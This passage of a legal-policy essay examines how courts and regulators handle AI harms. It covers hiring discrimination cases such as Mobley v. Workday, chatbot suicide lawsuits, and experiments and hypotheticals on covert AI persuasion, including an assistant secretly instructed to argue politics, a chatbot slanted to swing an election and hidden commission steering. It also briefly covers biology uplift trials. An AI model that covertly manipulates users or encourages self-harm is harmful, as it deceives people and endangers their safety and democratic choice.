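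The statistics also cannot identify the women who lost out. At equal rates, each group would have received 255 of the 510 interviews, so women lost 45. But the tool rejected 790 women, and each had only about a 6 percent chance of being one of the 45, far short of the usual standard for proving individual causation. Courts have sometimes divided the group's lost pay among everyone who might be owed it. If the tool had filled jobs instead of interviews, and each job was worth $40,000 in lost pay, the total would be $1.8 million, or about $2,280 for each rejected woman. Title VII does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact, so a court cannot increase the award to make up for employers who are never caught.

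### Experiments on language models

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a model invented CVs that differ only in details such as the name. Any consistent difference in the scores must then come from those details.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' race and sex assigned at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A 3-point gap between selection rates of 30 and 27 percent, for example, would give a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

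*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that whether a model discriminates between job candidates depends heavily on its instructions. In simple tests, telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

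Developers have since replaced most of these models, and neither experiment measured what real employers do. But the second experiment suggests that a developer's test of its model is a poor guide to how the model will behave once an employer has written its own instructions. Wang and Barocas (2025) make the same point about audits in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. If a system only predicts loan defaults, an auditor can test it on past cases with known outcomes, and another auditor can repeat the test. But a general-purpose model has no single task to test, and small changes in how a company uses it can change the result. A useful audit of such a model therefore has to test the employer's finished system.

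### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software from Workday, whose customers include many large employers, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

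His first difficulty was that Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that the company was not an employment agency either, because it did not recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The ruling let the claim continue without deciding whether Workday had discriminated.

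The agent theory matters because a lawsuit against the developer can combine records from many employers. If ten employers use the same tool, each with 100 men and 100 women, the gap at each employer could be due to chance. Their combined records are those in the table's second row, which are strong evidence that the gap is not due to chance.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the legal standard for this step was low, and Lin found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendations to screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

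In January 2026, Workday tried again to narrow the case, arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants claim disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. The age claim remains in the case. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing says in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the court's March 6 order changed little. In June, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

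On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing over age and to refuse a class action over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people. It says each customer decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, so combining customers' records could mix very different practices. It also says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and others contains no ages. Finally, Workday says applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not.

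That last comparison is weak. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the software was badly biased. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at each set. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the applicants, though an expert might estimate them from graduation dates on CVs, as analysts estimate loan applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

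Workday also argues that recruiters make the decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much this protects applicants. In the experiment, 528 people chose between candidates, and some participants received advice from a simulated AI that favoured one race. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 percent of the time.

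Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on March 9, 2027, when the case will be four years old and the court will still be considering who was scored.

### SafeRent and Earnest

Two smaller cases have ended in payment. In 2021 a property company turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had a housing voucher, because of her score from the tenant-screening company SafeRent. She offered references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the property company replied that it could not override the result.

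She and other tenants argued that the score counted credit history but ignored vouchers, and that this especially hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. According to their law firm, Cohen Milstein, public housing authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of voucher holders' rent, so landlords face much less risk than a credit record suggests. SafeRent's defence, similar to Workday's, was that landlords made the final decision, but the judge refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims on that ground, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reported.

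SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million in a settlement that the court approved in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent cannot give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). A third party acceptable to the tenants must validate any new score SafeRent plans to use, Fortune (2024) reported.

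Louis knew about the score because the property company told her that a screening service had caused the rejection. Federal credit-reporting law requires landlords to send such a notice and name the company that supplied the report. Few job applicants receive anything similar, which is partly why Mobley had to infer the use of AI from the time on an email.

In the second case, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in July 2025. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair lending, keep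 written policies for them and report its compliance to the attorney general.

A rejected borrower would have struggled to find any of this. Lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal, but they need not say how often they refuse people of each race. An attorney general, however, can demand the model's documentation and the company's records before anyone has proved a case.

### The federal retreat

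The federal government used to help plaintiffs in such cases. The Justice Department supported the tenants against SafeRent, and the EEOC supported Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, the pending charges that relied only on disparate impact.

The order could not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, and so can states under their own laws. Campbell announced the Earnest settlement less than three months after the order. But when the EEOC closes an applicant's charge, the applicant loses an investigator who could have obtained the employer's records at no charge. Private lawyers are a poor substitute if they cannot tell before suing whether the numbers will support a claim. Protection also now depends more on where an applicant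 lives.

### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone furthest in requiring companies to look for bias themselves. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature delayed the Act from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged it in court and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. The Act never took effect. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

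The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services. Its main requirements are:

- The deployer must give notice that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough.
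- Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain the software's role and how the person can ask for its name, version and developer.
- The person can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable.
- Developers and deployers must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years.

The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would also require deployers to give the principal reasons for a decision, and a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The attorney general's office has until January 1 to adopt final rules.

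Under these duties, Mobley would have learned that Workday's software had played a part in a decision, and the records might have shown whom the software scored, which Workday argues nobody knows. The law also partly settles who pays. In a state discrimination case, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. Kai Zenner, in the CEPA commentary, worried that AI companies would use such contracts against smaller European businesses.

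Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and record-keeping duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two fifths of one employee's time. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Business groups are still unhappy because that statement is not binding and they want at least a year to prepare, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The privacy group EPIC complains instead that the draft rules let deployers avoid responsibility.

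California's rules, which also start on January 1, give people more rights but cover fewer systems. A company must usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. California's rules don't cover a tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter who reviews them properly, but Colorado's probably do.

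### Is existing civil rights law enough?

a16z's argument that discrimination is already illegal, whatever tool the offender uses, is correct as a statement of law. SafeRent, Earnest and Workday all faced claims under laws that do not mention AI. Some states have removed any remaining doubt. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. There is also a risk that new duties push companies back to human decisions. Human recruiters have biases too, and a company can test software for bias much more easily than it can test a hundred managers.

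But existing law worked in the SafeRent and Earnest cases partly because a notice duty or a public enforcer made the harm visible, and hiring usually has neither. Some lawyers are trying to use existing law to get job applicants notice. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, the plaintiffs argue that the scores it gives applicants are consumer reports, which would entitle applicants to notice and a chance to correct errors. If such claims succeed, new notice laws will matter less.

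Notice alone would not solve the problem, because applicants would learn about the tool but not its selection rates. Suppose the rejected women lost $1.8 million in pay, as in the earlier example, and have a 2 percent chance of discovering the pattern and a 50 percent chance of winning if they do. The employer can expect to pay $18,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on an audit that would find and fix the bias. If it had to publish selection rates, and this raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, it could expect to pay $180,000 and the audit would be worth buying.

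Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish the selection rates by sex and race. The law doesn't cover age, so it would not have produced the figures missing from the Workday case. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, as one would expect if the people entitled to complain cannot see the harm.

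An employer may also avoid an audit because a bad result would help a plaintiff. Colorado's 2024 Act would have given companies some protection, because courts would have presumed that a company complying with its duties had taken reasonable care. Under the law that replaced it, compliance is no defence. A legislature that wants honest audits probably has to give some protection to companies that find a problem and fix it promptly, and penalise those that never look for one.

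### Scoring discrimination

| | Latency | Diffusion | Attributability | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending and tenant screening | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partly |
| Hiring without notice or audits | High | Medium | Medium | Partly |

Hiring scores high for latency because most rejected applicants will never learn of a pattern of discrimination, though a few, like Mobley, suspect one. Diffusion is medium because a single rejected applicant can seldom afford the statistical evidence, but a group or a public enforcer can. Attributability is below high because the defendants, though easy to find, hold the evidence and can dispute what it proves. Compensation is partial because a court can estimate a group's loss but may not know which members suffered it. Notice duties could reduce the latency for hiring to medium, and audits of each employer's finished system, with results open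 to enforcers, could raise attributability to high.

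## Manipulation of single users and of whole publics

The word "manipulation" covers both a chatbot that draws a teenager into months of talk about suicide and one that nudges a million voters towards a candidate. The teenager's family has a record of the messages, a company to sue and a loss that courts have long recognised. The voters have none of these, and most would never know they had been nudged. Commercial manipulation, such as steering customers towards a product or designing an app to be hard to put down, falls between the two.

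### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after an exchange in which the chatbot urged him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company.

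In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that those words were speech.

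The distinction between design and ideas matters because American courts can protect even very harmful words. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. Families therefore have good reason to base their claims on how a company built its chatbot instead of what the chatbot said.

Conway ruled only that the claims could proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed her view that the app was a product. Other courts can disagree with her. Still, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230. That federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post,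 but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system.

Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended conversations with under-18s in November 2025, before it settled. Legislators and regulators were pressing it too, but the change suggests that lawsuits can affect a company's conduct well before a verdict.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the delusion cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also say OpenAI could already block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If so, that would help show that a safer design was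 available, which plaintiffs must prove in many states.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both sides rely on the same chat history.

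The case is moving slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still approving a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

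Other lawsuits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One lawsuit is over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another is over whether it contributed to his. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the second while the state courts dealt with the first. A man with bipolar disorder has sued on his own behalf, alleging that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

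Tracing a harm is harder when the victim was not the user. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She could see the reports but not the chats that produced them. While a parent can often open a dead child's account, a stalking victim has to get the stalker's chats from the company or through a court.

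### Why the cause of a suicide stays in dispute

As with the advice on cleaning products, a transcript can prove what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. People already thinking about suicide may seek out a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, 72,000 of the 800 million users would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of their families would find distressing conversations on the users' phones.

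The same arithmetic shows how a serious harm could go unproved. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 percent, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, but the relative risk would be only 1.01, so the statistical chance that it had caused any particular death would be about 1 percent. A family therefore has to prove its case from the details of its own transcript. A transcript in which the chatbot told a boy to hide his plans from his mother is much stronger evidence than one in which it was merely sympathetic.

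American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death, which adds a legal obstacle to compensation. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide or had a special duty to prevent it, as a psychiatric hospital does. Courts have not yet settled how far these exceptions cover a company whose chatbot acts as a confidant.

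Earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim. California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which need not be the only factor. OpenAI's evidence about Raine's history could also help his parents if it shows that its system had received clear warning of the danger.

### Experiments on chatbots and mental health

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to see whether a chatbot causes suicides, but they can measure milder effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

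People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers had not assigned them to use it more, and growing loneliness may have made them talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

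Random assignment allows a comparison of designs, which is useful in a product liability case because a plaintiff usually has to show that a different design would have been safer. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and dependence was lowest with the engaging voice. These benefits faded with heavy use. The results count against the claim that a more human-like chatbot necessarily creates more dependence.

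However, people assigned to the engaging voice spent longer with the chatbot, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore hides any harm the voice did by keeping people talking. The participants were also a poor match for the people in the lawsuits. Their average age was 40, they spent about five minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

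### The state suits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument over causation. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. According to Stan, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

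*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

A state's claim that OpenAI misled parents about safety resembles the consumer protection cases over deception for money. A state that proves such a claim can usually obtain penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI can reply that a general promise of safety is too vague to mislead anyone, or that its statements were true for most users. The states' case would be strongest where OpenAI made specific safety claims that its own tests contradicted. Any penalties would normally go to the state,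 so families seeking compensation will still need to sue separately.

### Steering purchases

In the closest large experiment on how well AI can influence spending, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

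Unlike a fundraiser's purpose, a shopping assistant's may not be obvious. Suppose an assistant earns a hidden commission and steers two million customers into buying a product that costs $10 more than an equally good one. The customers lose $20 million in total, but each loses too little to sue over and may not know about the loss.

Proof could be fairly easy once an enforcer looked, because online companies routinely test changes on some of their customers. The company may therefore have already run a controlled experiment that measured the harm, which is true of few other AI harms. If it had randomly shown half of its customers the steered recommendations, its records would show how many more people bought the expensive product as a result.

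The law also lets enforcers act against deception. Hiding a paid recommendation can be deceptive, and the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. An assistant that openly and truthfully talked customers into things they later regretted buying would be much harder to challenge, because the law generally treats that as salesmanship.

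### The social media addiction trials

No court has yet decided whether a company is liable for making a chatbot compulsive to use, but juries have considered the question for social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

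The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that it found each company's negligence to be a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm, so she did not have to show that social media was the only cause of her depression and anxiety. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to News Radio 610's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

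Causation will remain difficult to prove in the cases that follow. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that before the next trials in California, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI's argument about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts raises the same problem of causation.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). That maximum is about 4,000 times Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles verdict, and roughly a month of its revenue at the 2025 level. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports that Meta must also add child-safety measures. Compulsive design was only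 part of the case, because the states had also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13.

These results are encouraging for the states suing OpenAI. A chatbot company may also have fewer defences than the social media companies, whose opponents had to separate the platforms' design from their users' posts to get around Section 230. But the first states sued Meta in 2023, after a generation of children had grown up with its products. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it, and a company that makes its product less compulsive may lose users to rivals that do not. Meta (2026) has since called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, pointing out that teenagers move between dozens of apps.

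Institutions have had less success in court than individual users and states. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. Courts are reluctant to compensate everyone who bears the wider costs of an injury to someone else, and they are even less likely to compensate harm to a whole electorate.

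### Experiments on political persuasion

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on many thousands of people. In most of these experiments, participants rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and found that the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. That was about four times the measured effect of traditional political advertising.

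| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | About 9 to 12 points with leading models | 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than 2,300 in the US | 2.3 to 3.9 points | About a third left weeks later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after a median of 10 months |
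| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | 3,160 | 1 point from hidden persuasion, 21 from one open attempt | Not reported |

The figure of about a third for Lin and colleagues comes from PsyPost. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems also beat elite debaters, including world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making far more factual claims than a person can type in the same time. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a chatbot of lying when it made more false claims. Victims of political manipulation are therefore unlikely to notice it themselves.

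A ten-point rise on a rating scale does not mean one person in ten would vote differently. But AI can affect what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour after a single conversation.

In all these experiments, researchers paid or invited people to talk to a chatbot that would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant was to raise the subject only when this seemed natural.

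After eight weeks, hidden persuasion had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect that was probably real. A single open attempt to persuade another group moved support by 21 points. The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Forty percent of targeted users never saw the policy mentioned, and the rest usually saw only a sentence or two about it.

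Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people's views are firmer. Users in the hidden persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, so a real company would lose customers. But the study tested only a change to the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, and its customers would not know they were in an experiment.

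### An election that nobody can sue over

Suppose a million people vote, and candidate A is on course to beat candidate B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. Half of the voters use a chatbot whose developer has secretly told it to favour B. If the chatbot moves 1% of those users from A to B, 5,000 people switch and B wins by 503,000 to 497,000. Moving anything over 0.4% of them would have been enough. Elections this close are rare but important. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

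A user who sued would have to show that the chatbot had changed their vote, and the chance that it changed any one user's vote is 1 percent. The 5,000 people who did switch probably believe that they made up their own minds. Even if one of them could prove that the chatbot was responsible, a court would have no loss to measure, since that person still voted freely and lost no money.

Researchers would also struggle to show that the chatbot had changed the election. To detect a one-point difference reliably, they would need to compare about 39,000 users with 39,000 similar people who did not use the chatbot. Finding similar people would be the harder part, because differences in age or education could easily shift the vote by more than one point. Velez and colleagues could measure an effect this small only because they had assigned the altered assistant at random.

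Tort law protects interests that belong to particular people, such as their health, property and reputation, but everyone shares the interest in an honest election or a well-informed public debate. US federal courts will not hear a complaint that every citizen could make, which they call a "generalised grievance". A losing candidate has suffered a more personal loss, but damages are not available for losing to an opponent with a more persuasive supporter. The candidate can contest the result, usually within days or weeks, but generally has to show illegal votes or serious faults in how officials ran the election.

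The developer in the example has records and can be located. A foreign government could run a similar campaign with an open-weight model and leave no records or known location. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model small enough to run on a laptop and had it write at least a dozen replies at each turn, then send the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

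### What the First Amendment rules out

A legislature could create a new right to sue over election manipulation, but the US Constitution would strictly limit it because political speech receives the strongest protection. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements lose protection simply because they are false.

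In 2024 California passed a law, AB 2839, that let candidates, election officials and anyone who received a materially deceptive election deepfake sue the person who distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it about two weeks after it took effect and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that the state had a strong interest in protecting elections, but thought the law suppressed too much satire and criticism when less restrictive options were available. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

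Narrower claims can survive. A candidate can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact, but must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. States can probably also punish deliberate lies about when and how to vote. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

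None of this covers persuasion that is one-sided but not defamatory. A company that told its chatbot to favour a candidate could compare itself to a newspaper endorsing one. Its First Amendment defence might be stronger than Character.AI's, because a deliberate political message looks more like protected speech than a reply that nobody at the company intended. Lawmakers would probably have more success requiring companies to disclose such instructions than banning the instructions, though courts also limit how far a government can compel speech.

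### Scores for each kind of manipulation

| | Latency | Diffusion | Attributability | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or delusion after chatbot use | Low | Low | Medium | Partly |
| Design for compulsive use | High | Medium | Medium | Partly |
| Hidden steering of purchases | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Political persuasion of a whole public | High | High | Low | No |

The first row's attributability would be high if it depended only on identifying the product, but companies can seriously dispute what caused the harm. It falls to low when the victim is not the user and cannot get a record of the conversation. Compulsive use is rated high for latency because the harm can build up over a childhood, as it did for the plaintiff in Los Angeles.

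The attributability rating for political persuasion could move to medium when a company slants its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could notice a change by regularly asking it the same questions. They could do this before an election, without proving that anyone's vote had changed.

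## Help with biological weapons

The victims of a biological attack would have a stronger claim than voters who had used a slanted chatbot. They would be ill or dead, courts have long compensated such injuries, and the police would search hard for whoever was responsible. But for the victims to win against the developer of an AI model that had helped the attacker, someone would have to trace the attack to a person and show that the person succeeded because of the model. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to help from AI, so the evidence comes from experiments, developers' own assessments and older attacks.

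### How much do models help?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model increases a person's chance of success beyond what other available sources allow. If someone has a 2 percent chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, and adding a model raises it to 6 percent, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of three. A model that only repeats what anyone can find online provides none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has therefore compared people who had its model with people who had only the internet, giving each group up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

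Planning is easier than laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

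The effect was much smaller than expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 forecasters with strong track records and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology. On average, they predicted that 27 percent of the people with models would finish, and 12 percent of those without. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which makes it weak evidence that models do not help.

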